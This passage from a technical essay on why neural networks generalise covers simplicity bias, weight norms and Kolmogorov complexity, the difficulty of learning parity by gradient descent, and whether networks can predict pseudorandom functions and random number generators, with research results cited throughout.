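Guessing would give 10%, so the network's design accounts for a lot of its success even without gradient descent. But gradient descent did better at every size, and its advantage was largest with the least data. The gap narrowed with more data in most cases, although for a deeper network on digits it grew from 8 to 13 percentage points between 300 and 600 examples. Because 600 examples is very few by modern standards, the experiment doesn't show whether the gap would close with much more data.

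The gap of 30 percentage points is hard to reconcile with the idea that gradient descent merely samples from the functions that fit the training data. The difference may come from restricting each weight to two possible values, or from the tasks. Pakman and colleagues regard the volume hypothesis as compatible with simplicity bias. In their view, simple functions take up a lot of weight space because of the network's design, and these functions generalise when the correct function is also simple.

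Gradient descent is itself biased towards some solutions, and mathematicians can describe this bias exactly for linear models. Suppose a model predicts 3u + 4v for its only training example, where u and v are its weights and the correct answer is 25. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent always changes them in the ratio 3 to 4, so it stops at u = 3 and v = 4. The squares of these weights add up to 25, the smallest sum for any pair that fits. For comparison, u = 0 and v = 6.25 also fit, but their squares add up to about 39. Zhang and colleagues pointed out this bias towards small weights in 2017 as a possible clue to how larger networks generalise.

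### Small weights and short programs

Engineers also deliberately push weights towards zero, usually with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step of training. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves that, for one kind of network, small weights correspond to a short program.

The theorem covers looped transformers, which apply the same layer again and again and gain memory as they run, so they can carry out any computation that a computer can. Each weight must be a whole multiple of some fixed step. Measure the size of each weight in these steps, square it, and add up the results for the whole network. The smallest total for any network that computes a function f is approximately

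K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where K(f) is the true Kolmogorov complexity of f, and the approximation gets better as K(f) increases. Adding up the sizes without squaring them gives the same formula.

The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks. A network with N non-zero weights can be turned into a program that lists where they are. Each position takes about log₂ N bits, so the program has about N log₂ N bits, and the function's complexity K(f) cannot be much larger. In the other direction, a network can store any program in the pattern of which weights are zero and which are one step in size. Each non-zero weight carries about log₂ N bits through its position, and a comparatively small circuit reads and runs the program. The two conversions give nearly matching bounds on N, so the smallest possible N is close to K(f) / log₂ K(f).

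The match is close only for extremely long programs. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives a total of about 50,000, but the pattern Musat constructs would need about 375,000 non-zero weights.

Musat also shows that, with the right amount of weight decay, the network that best meets the training objective provides almost the shortest possible two-part description of the data. This doesn't prove the third premise, because it is about the best possible network, not the one that training finds. For the pseudorandom vault door, the best network would contain the key, which no known training method could find. The proof also doesn't explain Mingard and colleagues' results with random weights. Musat proves that, among very large looped networks with random, independent weights, either almost none have small weights or almost all never produce any output.

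For ordinary networks, which do not loop, Ebtekar and colleagues cite a result by Jacot that, under certain assumptions, relates one measure of weight size to the size of the smallest logical circuit that computes the same function. It is not yet clear whether ordinary training makes that measure small.

### Whether simplicity explains generalisation

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that a bias towards simple functions does not explain why networks generalise. The Occam bound applies to any small set of rules, whether or not the rules are simple. Explanations like Mingard and colleagues' start instead with a network that can represent a vast number of functions, and appeal to the simplicity of the one it learns. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of a single function to generalisation. They doubt there will be one, because simplicity depends on the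 language used to describe the function, as the "grue" example showed. They think calling the bias "Occam's razor" presents a large assumption as an established principle.

Ebtekar and colleagues give an example of the difficulty. Suppose a function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18, returns numbers in the same range, and gives 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. The obvious guess is that it always returns its input, which would give 0 for 0. But the remainder of x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 after division by 19 also fits all three examples, and it gives 9 for 0. Each function belongs to a natural-looking family of 361 functions, so family size is no reason to prefer one over the other. Judging that the cubic family was chosen to fit the data, as most people would, already relies on a sense of which functions are simple.

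Some theorems do come close to what Sterkenburg and colleagues ask for. They start with a probability for each function, such as Mingard and colleagues' P(f), that is fixed before anyone sees the data. Suppose random weights have a probability q of fitting all m training examples. Then a network chosen at random from those that fit will probably have an error of no more than about ln(1/q)/m. If there are 1,000 examples and q is one in a million, the error is probably below about 1.4%. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the limits from a related group of theorems are tight only if the functions that fit the data were also given a high probability in advance, and that this is an assumption about the problem.

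This reply is correct, but the assumption can be tested against the data. With 1,000 random yes-or-no labels, q would typically be around 2^−1000 or less, and the limit would be no better than guessing. If q is instead one in a million, the limit applies even if most of the world is not simple, as long as new cases come from the same source as the training examples. But q is very hard to estimate for large networks, so this is more an answer in principle than a way to check real systems. It also doesn't explain why simple functions fit real data so often.

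### Why real data might favour simple functions

Mingard and colleagues agree that the bias is only half of the explanation, and that the data must also have simple structure. Researchers have given several reasons to expect that it does.

The boldest view is that simplicity is a basic principle of reasoning. The philosopher Eddy Chen argues that people should regard simpler candidates for laws of nature as more likely to be true. He accepts that nobody can ultimately justify this principle, but argues that reasoning from experience needs some starting point and that this is a good one. Even if he is right, the principle gives us a reason to expect simplicity but doesn't explain why it exists.

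The success of neural networks across so many sciences is also decent evidence that much scientific data is simple in the relevant sense. In an article for Oxford Physics, Ard Louis, one of Mingard's co-authors, suggests that the networks' bias "must mirror something deep about the structure of the natural world". But Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that it would be circular to then use the world's simplicity to explain the networks' success.

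Louis also mentions that evolution has a bias of the same mathematical form, which helps explain why so many protein complexes are symmetrical. This kind of reason is more useful because it identifies a process that makes simple things common. If random mutations produce simple shapes more often than complex ones, a learner with a similar bias will predict those shapes well. It might not do well on data from another process.

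The way people collect data may also make it simpler. Scientists choose what to measure, standardise their instruments and sort the results into categories. Sterkenburg and colleagues think this could explain some of the patterns that networks find, but acknowledge that it applies less to internet text, which people wrote for other reasons.

The best-supported reasons concern particular kinds of data. Batterman and Woodward argue that natural images have distinctive statistical patterns, which deep networks are well suited to finding. Researchers can test this claim by measuring images, but it is much narrower than a general law of simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite later work by Teney and others, which found that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks suits image classification but not some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data.

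Ebtekar and colleagues argue that no amount of past success can justify a simplicity bias. They apply the no-free-lunch theorem to whole problems instead of single examples. If every sequence of problems is possible and equally likely, having solved a thousand problems with simple answers is no evidence about the next one. The same argument applies to evolution. If each creature in a population answered questions according to a random function and died when it gave a wrong answer, the survivors would do no better than chance on the next question, provided the population started with every function in equal numbers.

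Their alternative is to favour accessible predictors, which someone could specify briefly using the information they already have. They formalise this with Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that combines the predictions of all possible programs and gives shorter programs more weight. In their version, programs can also look up the learner's background information. They measure a predictor's loss in bits, as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. They prove that the ideal method's total loss exceeds any rival's by at most a constant plus the information about the data that is in the rival's code but not in the background information.

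For example, a rival could predict next year's lottery numbers only if its code already contained information about them, and nobody can write such code. If a rival takes 1,000 bits to specify given the background information, its total advantage over a million predictions is at most about 1,000 bits plus the constant, or roughly a thousandth of a bit per prediction.

This is a strong argument for favouring short programs, and it doesn't assume that the world is simple. But it shows only that no available method would do much better than the ideal one, and Ebtekar and colleagues accept that the ideal method might still predict badly. The ideal method is also impossible to compute, and they describe the evidence as preliminary that neural networks approximate it. The theorem is therefore more useful as a guide to how a learner should reason than as an explanation of why actual networks do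 well.

The case for compact world models can survive most of this dispute, because its third premise is only that networks find short descriptions where they exist. But the premise does depend on the language used to measure description length. Mingard and colleagues' networks favoured functions with repetitive output tables, while Teney and colleagues' favoured functions that vary slowly. The bound on P(f) is only an upper limit, so there may be functions that take one line of Python to write but that random networks almost never compute.

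## Parity, a short rule that gradient descent struggles to find

Neural networks are notoriously bad at learning parity rules, such as one where a vault with 100 lamps opens when an odd number of lamps in a hidden set of 50 are on. A string of 100 bits, with a 1 for each lamp in the set and a 0 for every other lamp, fully specifies this rule, so the common diagnosis that parity has no pattern to compress is wrong. Parity is therefore a counterexample to the premise that trained networks find short descriptions where they exist.

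### Solving for the hidden set

The rule is also easy to find by algebra. Each lamp gets an unknown, which is 1 if the lamp belongs to the hidden set and 0 if it doesn't. If only lamps 3, 8 and 20 are on and the door opens, the unknowns for those three lamps add up to an odd number. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for simultaneous equations, adds these equations together until each has only one unknown left. With 100 lamps, 100 random examples are often not enough, because some repeat information in others, but with 110 the chance of failure is below one in a thousand. The work grows with the cube of the number of lamps, so 100 lamps take about a million simple operations.

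This method works only if its examples are correct, because adding equations together also combines their errors. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2003) calculate in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* that if the robot misrecords a quarter of the door's responses, the sum of s records is right with probability 1/2 + (1/2)^(s+1). A single record is right 75% of the time, the sum of two 62.5% and the sum of ten 50.05%. With 100 lamps, elimination typically adds about 50 records to isolate one unknown, so the result is practically no better than a coin toss.

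The robot could instead pick 100 records and hope they are all right. If 1% of records are wrong, this works more than a third of the time, so a few attempts are enough. If a quarter are wrong, the chance is about one in three trillion. A thousand records would still almost certainly be enough to identify the right set if the robot could test all 2^100 candidates. Blum and colleagues found a faster method, but its running time still grows almost exponentially with the number of lamps.

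### Why the gradient barely depends on the answer

Gradient descent struggles even when every example is correct. Suppose a learner has identified 49 of the 50 lamps. Its predictions are right only when the missing lamp is off, which is half the time, so it does no better than chance. Any other wrong set does equally badly. Two parities disagree when an odd number of the lamps that belong to only one of the two sets are on, which happens in exactly half of all patterns. Different parities are therefore uncorrelated, and the learner's error stays the same until its set is exactly right.

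The gradient averages, over the examples, how a small change in each weight would affect the error. The hidden set affects the gradient only through the correlation between the door's behaviour and the resulting change in the network's output. No function can correlate strongly with many parities, because the squares of its correlations with all 2^100 of them add up to the function's average squared value. The squared correlation with a typical parity is therefore a tiny fraction of that total.

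Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turn this into a bound. Let H be a collection of possible targets that are uncorrelated with one another, and let |H| be their number. For any fixed setting w of the weights, the variance of the gradient from one target to another is at most

G(w)² / |H|,

where G(w)² limits the average squared rate at which the network's output changes with its weights. The bound applies to every architecture, so a deeper or wider network does not escape it. The table shows what it implies for 100 lamps, taking G(w) to be 1.

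| Lamps in the hidden set | Possible sets | Bits needed to name the set | Typical difference the target makes to the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 7 | At most 0.1 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 17 | At most 0.0025 |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10^13 | 44 | At most 2 × 10^−7 |
| 50 | 1.0 × 10^29 | 96 | At most 3 × 10^−15 |

From the first row to the last, the description becomes about 14 times longer and the number of candidates rises by a factor of 10^27. Training estimates the gradient from a sample of m examples, with a random error of roughly 1/√m, so detecting a difference of 3 × 10^−15 would take about 10^29 examples. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks that had more than enough units to represent any parity. Accuracy fell as they added input bits, and at around 30 bits it stayed at chance for as long as they could reasonably train.

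The statistical query model, an older theory of learning that Michael Kearns introduced, explains why Gaussian elimination succeeds here and gradient descent does not. A learner in this model can ask only for averages, such as how often the first lamp is on when the door opens, and never sees individual examples. Each answer may be off by a tolerance τ. Blum and colleagues state a theorem that a learner needs at least ½N^(1/3) queries, or a tolerance finer than one part in that number, to do noticeably better than chance on a class that contains N uncorrelated functions. For the sets of three lamps, ½N^(1/3) is only 27. For the sets of 50, it is about two billion, and it grows exponentially as lamps are added.

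Gradient descent on a large sample fits this model because each gradient is an average, while Gaussian elimination does not because it adds particular examples together. Methods limited to averages handle unreliable data better, since random errors in the labels largely cancel out.

Gradient descent struggles with parity because the error surface is nearly flat in places, not because training gets stuck in the wrong place. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, study tree tensor networks, a simplified relative of neural networks that can represent every parity. They prove that these networks have no bad local minima among solutions with the smallest possible weights. But around one half-learned solution for n bits, the error falls no faster than about the (n/2)th power of the distance moved. With 100 bits, a step of 0.1 would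 reduce the error by something like 10^−50.

### A network built to run another algorithm

The impossibility results all assume some imprecision in the gradients, and some let an adversary choose the errors. Without such errors, gradient descent can do much more. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove that a network with a specially built starting state can learn anything an efficient algorithm can learn, including parities. The training must use one example at a time, but it can tolerate moderate random noise.

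Without knowing the hidden set, the builder arranges the starting weights so that each update carries out a step of another learning algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination, using the network's weights as its memory. This is possible because the gradient from a single example can record that example. Averaging over many examples loses the details, and Abbe and Sandon prove that the method breaks down with large enough batches.

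The exception shows that neural networks trained with gradient updates can learn parity in principle. It offers little support for the premise about short descriptions, because the builder had already supplied the method of solution. An earlier experiment, in Abbe and Sandon's *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), better shows what happens with ordinary random starting weights. They made 1,000 images of a 13 × 13 grid, coloured each square black or white at random, and trained a network to tell whether the number of black squares was odd. The network learned the answers for all 1,000 images but did no better than chance on new ones. Gaussian elimination would have needed about 180 images to find the rule. The rule uses every square, so describing it doesn't even require specifying a hidden set.

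### Small hidden sets

Networks can learn a parity if the hidden set is small. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on sparse parities, with up to 30 bits and hidden sets of two to four. With a suitable learning rate, every kind succeeded in at least a fifth of its runs. The number of training steps grew roughly as n^O(k), which is the number of bits, n, raised to a multiple of the hidden set's size, k. This is close to the lower limit for methods that use statistical queries, but far above the number of examples needed to identify the set. If the hidden set were three lamps out of 100, someone who checked all 161,700 possible sets would need about 24 examples to find the right one.

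For most of training, the networks seemed to learn nothing, and then their error suddenly fell to zero. Barak and colleagues argue that the networks were not searching at random until they hit on the answer. A random search is more likely to succeed on its first attempt than on any later one, yet in a million runs no network succeeded unusually early. The time to success also depended much more on the starting weights than on which examples came up.

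Barak and colleagues found that training makes steady progress that doesn't show up in the error rate. The gradient for a unit's weight on a lamp depends on how strongly the unit responds to a slightly different parity. This is the parity of the hidden set with that lamp removed if it belongs to the set, or added if it doesn't. Units usually respond more strongly to the parity of smaller sets, so the weights on the right lamps get slightly larger updates. These differences accumulate until the network can compute the parity. In an idealised network that they could analyse fully, the error stays above 49% for almost all of training.

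A wider network can do more of the search at once. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) describes a network with a separate group of units for every possible set of k − 1 lamps. A single sufficiently precise gradient is then enough to identify the hidden set of k. With 100 lamps, this takes 14,850 units for a hidden set of three and about 5 × 10^30 for a hidden set of 50.

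### Transformers and sensitive functions

Transformers have another difficulty with parity, even when there is no hidden set. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain it through average sensitivity, which is the number of input bits that would each change a function's output if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. The parity of n bits has an average sensitivity of n, because flipping any bit changes the output. A copy of the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1, and a majority vote has roughly √n.

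A transformer combines information from different parts of its input through attention, which takes weighted averages. When an average covers many bits, flipping one has little effect. To compute parity, the network must magnify this small effect, either with large weights or through layer normalisation. The same magnification makes the network fragile. Hahn and Rofin prove that if a transformer computes parity, tiny random changes to its weights substantially change its answers on long enough inputs. Gradient descent is unlikely to reach such transformers because they occupy isolated points in the space of possible weights.

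They also trained transformers on random functions of ten bits, using only 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs. On the remaining inputs, the transformers behaved as if the functions were less sensitive than they were, and this effect was stronger with less training data. This is a simplicity bias if simplicity means low sensitivity, and by that measure parity is the most complex function.

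The theorem concerns very long inputs and describes where the solutions are, not how training proceeds. It also covers only transformers in which every position can attend to every other, whereas most language models attend only to earlier text. Still, the bias does seem to come from the architecture. Hahn and Rofin cite experiments in which recurrent networks, which read their input one bit at a time, easily learned to compute the parity of a whole string and could then do so for longer strings.

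### More data and noisy data

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compares transformers with simple feed-forward networks, which pass all the input bits through a few layers of units without attention. The hidden set always contained half of the bits. The feed-forward networks reliably learned parities of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples, and up to 22 bits from 80,000. There are 65,536 possible 16-bit inputs, far more than the 8,000 examples, so the networks were not simply memorising the answers. They learned parity rather than one of the many other rules that fitted the examples, but they needed far more data than Gaussian elimination, which would have needed only about 26 examples.

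The transformers did worse with more data when Paren fixed the number of training steps. The table shows their results for parities of 18 bits. In the last column, the number of steps is proportional to the number of examples.

| Training examples | Accuracy on training examples, 10,000 steps | Accuracy on new examples, 10,000 steps | Accuracy on new examples, steps in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
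| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% |

With 2,400 examples, the transformer memorised the training set. With 80,000 and the fixed number of steps, it could not fit its training set. More steps fixed this at 18 bits, but at 22 bits a transformer with 240,000 examples still fitted its training set less well than one with 24,000, despite training for ten times as many steps. Paren suggests that more varied data makes the useful part of each gradient harder to distinguish from noise, but has not tested this explanation. The transformers were better than the feed-forward networks at ignoring wrong labels and worse at learning large parities. Attention may not be the only reason for these differences, because the transformers also had about 35 times as many weights and different training settings.

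Errors in the inputs have a different effect from errors in the labels. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, trained transformers on strings in which some bits had flipped at random, then tested them on correct strings. For parities of four bits out of 20, the transformers recovered the true rule more often than LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network. But the transformers usually failed on 3,200 random functions that depended on only five to eight bits.

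Parity is unusually well suited to this test. Suppose the robot misreads each lamp a quarter of the time. If the door opens when an odd number of three lamps are on, applying the true rule to the robot's readings gives the right answer 56% of the time, and no other rule does better. Now suppose the door opens only when all three lamps are on. Even when the robot reads all three as on, they are all on only 42% of the time, so a robot that learned to predict as well as possible from its readings would always predict that the door will stay shut, and would not learn how the door works.

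For most random functions, as for the second door, the best rule for noisy readings is less sensitive than the true one. Any learner that was good at predicting its training data would therefore show much of the same failure. To isolate the effect of the transformers' bias, Peters and colleagues chose a function for which the true rule and a much less sensitive rule predicted noisy examples almost equally well. The transformers moved towards the less sensitive rule. They could learn the true rule when the training objective also rewarded sensitivity, but only if the reward was about the right strength.

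### Learning through intermediate steps

Parity becomes much easier if the learner can work it out in stages. For example, if the second and fourth of five lamps are on, and the hidden set is the first, second and fourth, the running parity is 0 after the first lamp, 1 after the second and 0 after the fourth. Each step depends on only two bits, the previous result and one more lamp.

*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers on 30-bit strings with and without these running results. Including them reduced the growth in the number of examples needed from exponential to linear in the size of the hidden set. The transformers could represent the function either way, but the running results made it easier to learn. Once the previous result is known, the next one correlates with exactly one lamp, which the gradient can identify. Language models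 use a similar method, called chain of thought, when they write out their working before answering.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, arrange the steps as a tree, in which the network combines bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on. They prove that a one-layer transformer can learn any such parity in a single gradient update if it sees the correct intermediate results during training. When it has to build on its own results instead, it can still learn quickly if it has extra data for checking them.

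These are large improvements, but the learner also gets much more information. Only someone who already knows the hidden set can write down the correct intermediate results. Given those results, an ordinary program could find each lamp in a running parity from about 14 examples, by looking for the lamp that is on exactly when the result changes. This replaces one search among 10^29 sets with 50 easy searches, each among at most 100 lamps. These findings therefore explain why worked solutions help, but they do not show that a network would discover the steps from final answers alone.

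Supervising the parts helps with other tasks too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed networks several pictures of sloping lines and asked for the parity of the slopes. Networks that were also given the correct slope for each picture learned far faster than those given only the final answer. With enough pictures, the networks given only the final answer made no progress at all.

The steps also help with the parity of a whole string, where there is no hidden set to reveal, because each step has low sensitivity. Hahn and Rofin found that transformers trained to produce the running parity did not become fragile even with strings of about 300 bits. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) shows that a one-layer transformer trained on a simpler task, checking whether a string contains an even number of changes from one letter to another, can then compute parity by repeatedly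 applying what it learned, without further training.

### Rules that give partial credit

Some functions contain intermediate steps that gradient descent can learn one at a time. Suppose the vault has a dial instead of a lock, and its reading is the sum of three numbers, each +1 or −1. The first depends on whether lamp 7 is on, the second on the parity of lamps 7 and 31, and the third on the parity of lamps 7, 31 and 58. Lamp 7 correlates with the reading by itself, so gradient descent can find it first, then a second lamp that matters in combination with it, and then a third. This leaves 100 + 99 + 98 = 297 possibilities to consider, compared with 161,700 if the reading depended only on the parity of three lamps.

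*The staircase property* (2021) calls functions like this staircases and proves that certain networks learn them efficiently, with later layers building on what earlier layers have learned. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) broadens the condition to cover functions in which each term adds at most one new bit to those in earlier terms. For two-layer networks and functions of a few bits, this broader condition is necessary and nearly sufficient for efficient learning by gradient descent. A parity of several bits is the last term of a staircase without the earlier ones. The full staircase is much easier to learn than the parity, even though it takes longer to describe.

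The inputs can also provide partial credit. If each lamp is on only 10% of the time, a learner that has found 49 of the 50 lamps gives the right answer about 90% of the time, compared with 50% if each lamp is on half the time. Barak and colleagues cite several studies in which networks learned parities efficiently from inputs with helpful patterns like this. The difficulty of learning parity therefore depends on both the rule and the data, so the length of the rule alone does not determine it.

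### Short rules that networks almost never express

The bound on how often random networks compute a function is only an upper limit, so some simple functions can still be very rare. The parity of all 100 lamps takes one line to state, but Hahn and Rofin's theorem implies that transformers computing functions this sensitive to their inputs occupy very little of the space of possible weights.

Earlier experiments with random networks fit this explanation. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) looked at functions of seven bits that output 1 for half of all inputs. The most probable were the seven that copy one input bit. Parity also outputs 1 for half of all inputs and has a short description, but flipping any input bit changes its output. Mingard and colleagues expect functions with low sensitivity to be simple, but parity shows that a simple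 function can have high sensitivity.

The premise about trained networks therefore needs to be narrower. Ordinary training tends to find a short rule when parts of it already improve predictions and the network's architecture can express it without delicate adjustments. An agent could fail to open the vault for its whole life even though 100 bits would describe the lock.

How much this matters in practice depends on how many useful rules resemble parity. Abbe and Sandon argue that labels for natural images usually do not. For example, whether a photograph was taken outdoors correlates with the objects in it and with whether its top left pixel is sky blue. A random network already computes something slightly related to that pixel's colour, so training has a correlation to build on. By contrast, *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) finds that the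 sensitivity of multiplication, like that of parity, grows in proportion to input length. Transformers should therefore find it hard to learn multiplication of long numbers in a single step, even though the method is short.

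## Random and pseudorandom functions, where no pattern can be extracted

Gradient descent fails on parity locks, but simple algebra can solve them. No efficient method can learn random tables or pseudorandom functions. Pseudorandom functions have short rules that no efficient learner can find, so they are a deeper exception than parity to the premise that trained networks find short descriptions where they exist.

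### Random functions

Suppose the vault's builder tossed a coin for each of the 2^100 lamp patterns and set the door to open for each pattern that got heads. The tosses were independent, so nothing the robot has seen changes the odds for a new pattern. If the robot recorded one pattern a second for a century, it would have about three billion, and the chance that the next random pattern was among them would be about one in 4 × 10^20. By the counting argument, it almost certainly could not compress the recorded answers by more than a few bits.

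In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang and colleagues trained networks on images after replacing some or all of the labels with random ones. Fully random labels leave no pattern linking image to label. As the share of random labels in CIFAR-10 approached 100%, the error on new images approached 90%, the same as guessing among its ten categories. The networks began to fit their training labels sooner when the images were scrambled pixels or pure noise than when they were photographs, probably because noise images are easier to tell apart.

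Networks trained on random labels can still learn patterns in the images, however. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), networks trained first on random labels and then on new images from the same dataset. The earlier training sometimes helped with the second task, because photographs have statistical patterns whatever their labels, but sometimes hurt because the later layers had become too specialised. The robot would get no such benefit from random lamp patterns, which have no regularities to learn.

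### Short programs that nobody can find

Multiplying two 300-digit prime numbers takes a computer a fraction of a second, but nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover the two primes from the product. Cryptographers call a function one-way if it is easy to compute but hard to reverse. More exactly, if someone picks an input at random and reveals only the output, no efficient program has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Most of modern cryptography depends on one-way functions, but nobody has proved that they exist. A proof would also settle the P versus NP problem.

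A one-way function is enough to build a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random key into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to turn such a generator into a pseudorandom function. Suppose the vault feeds a 128-bit key into a generator that outputs 256 bits. It keeps the first half of the output if the first lamp is off and the second half if it is on. It feeds those 128 bits back into the generator, uses the second lamp to choose a half, and continues through all 100 lamps. The first bit of the final result determines whether the door opens. The vault can compute the answer for any of the 2^100 patterns in 100 quick steps. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali proved that anyone who could tell this function from a random table could also tell the generator's output from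 coin tosses.

No efficient learner can predict such a door's responses to new patterns noticeably better than chance. Suppose one were right 51% of the time. We could then train it on an unknown door and check 100,000 of its predictions. If the door followed a random table, the accuracy would almost certainly be within half a percentage point of 50%. A result of 51% would therefore show that the door was pseudorandom, which by definition no efficient test can do. The definition also covers tests that choose their own inputs, so the robot would do no better if it could set the lamps itself. Trying every key at 10^18 keys a second would take about ten trillion years.

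Some rules much simpler than elaborate cryptographic programs are also this hard to learn. In 1989 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved that learning logical formulas, or machines with a limited number of internal states, well enough to predict even slightly better than chance would make it possible to break standard cryptography. The same is true of circuits with a few layers of threshold units, which are essentially small neural networks. So if that cryptography is secure, a small network can compute some functions that no efficient method can learn from examples, whatever form the learner's own rule takes. The proofs work by hiding a cryptographic secret inside the rule, so they show that these classes contain hard rules, but not that a typical rule is hard or that hard rules are common in nature.

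### Which random number generators networks can predict

Most programs that need random numbers use generators that pass statistical tests but are not cryptographically secure. A linear congruential generator multiplies its last number by a, adds c, and keeps the remainder after division by m. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, starting from 0, it produces 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8 and so on. These numbers alternate between odd and even, although they look jumbled. When m is a power of two, the last binary digit repeats every two steps, the one before it every four, and so on. A network can therefore learn the pattern in parts, as it can with staircase functions.

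*(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) reports that transformers learned to continue sequences like these for values of a and c that were not in their training data, with a fixed m of up to 2^32 (about four billion). They could also continue sequences with unfamiliar values of m up to 65,536.

Permuted congruential generators do the same calculation internally, but scramble each number before they output it by shifting and combining its binary digits and leaving some out. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained transformers on small versions of these generators. With a 16-bit internal number and an 8-bit output, the transformers predicted the next output almost perfectly after seeing 128 outputs of a new sequence, while guessing would be right once in 256 tries. In a separate test on linear generators, a transformer that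 saw only the leading binary digit of each 16-bit number still predicted the 256th digit with 95% accuracy.

Larger generators were much harder to learn. A transformer needed to see about ½√m outputs before it reached 90% accuracy, which is 1,024 outputs for m = 2^22, the largest size Tao and Barkeshli tried. At m = 2^20, a transformer that started from random weights was only 4% accurate on the 640th output after 75,000 training steps. It did much better if it started from the weights of a network that had already learned a smaller generator.

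The default generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library, is of this type, with m = 2^128. If the trend continued, a transformer would need about 9 × 10^18 outputs to predict it. But Tao and Barkeshli cite a 2020 attack that lets someone who knows how the generator works recover its internal state from 64 outputs, using at most 20,000 hours of processor time. The outputs therefore contain a pattern, though transformers cannot yet exploit it.

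There is less evidence on the Mersenne Twister, the generator in Python's standard library. Li and Zeng (2025) report that a transformer predicted shortened versions of its output with 70% to 80% accuracy, but they used very little data (*Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation*). The result is plausible because each new number depends on only three of the previous 624 (*Software Platform for Hybrid Pseudo-Random Sequence Generation and Predictability Analysis*, 2026). The generator also uses the same odd-or-even arithmetic as parity, so Gaussian elimination can recover its internal state from enough outputs.

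The review *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) reports that neural networks have partly succeeded against deliberately weakened ciphers but not against full-strength ones. Researchers found no exploitable pattern in the output of AES, a standard cipher, when they used it properly, but they did find one when they used a mode that always encrypts identical blocks the same way.

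In *Strengthening the No-Go Theorem for QRNGs*, Mongia, Kumar and colleagues (2025) report an apparent exception. Their small recurrent network predicted the next byte from the cipher ChaCha20 correctly 6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for guessing. They do not explain why. Such a large weakness in a heavily studied cipher would be a major discovery, so a mistake in preparing the data seems more likely.

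### Separating structure from randomness

Kolmogorov complexity does not capture the difference between a useful pattern and a pseudorandom one. A million bits from a pseudorandom generator have a description of a few thousand bits at most, but this is no help to an observer who cannot find it. Finzi and colleagues therefore add a time limit to the two-part description length. They consider every program P that assigns probabilities to the possible data X and runs within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

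|P| + E[ log₂(1/P(X)) ],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E[…] is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. The epiplexity of the data is the length of the winning program. The time-bounded entropy is the other term, the part that remains unpredictable. For the robot's record of 10,000 moves, the epiplexity is about 100 bits, for the rule that moves work 90% of the time, and the time-bounded entropy is about 4,700 bits, for the detail of which moves failed.

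Finzi and colleagues prove that pseudorandom output has almost no epiplexity. Suppose a generator stretches a random key into n bits, and no efficient test can distinguish the output from coin tosses with an advantage greater than ε. Then, for an observer limited to efficient programs, the time-bounded entropy is between n − 2 − nε and n + c, and the epiplexity is at most c + nε, where c is a small constant. For example, a million bits generated from a 128-bit key have at most 128 bits of ordinary entropy but close to a million bits of time-bounded entropy.

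By a form of the counting argument, a program can save t or more bits on at most one in 2^t of all possible strings. An efficient program that did so noticeably more often on the generator's output could be used to distinguish that output from coin tosses, which pseudorandomness rules out. So no efficient program saves more than about one bit on average. That saving is too small to offset the added length of any program longer than the trivial one, which treats all strings as equally likely.

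The theorem is about keys chosen at random. For a single vault door, a program could include the 128-bit key and predict every answer. Given enough data, this would be the best program under the definition of epiplexity, so the door would have small epiplexity and almost no time-bounded entropy, even though no learner could find the program. The definition limits the time a program takes to run but not the time needed to find it. When Finzi and colleagues measure epiplexity with neural networks, however, their time limit includes training, and an efficient training method would not find the key.

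### Measuring structure from loss curves

The number of bits needed to store all of a trained network's weights would greatly overstate how much it has learned. Finzi and colleagues instead estimate this from how the network's loss falls during training. Before the network trains on each new example, they record how many bits it would need to encode that example. They subtract the number of bits the finished network needs, then add up the differences. The total is the area between the loss curve and its final level.

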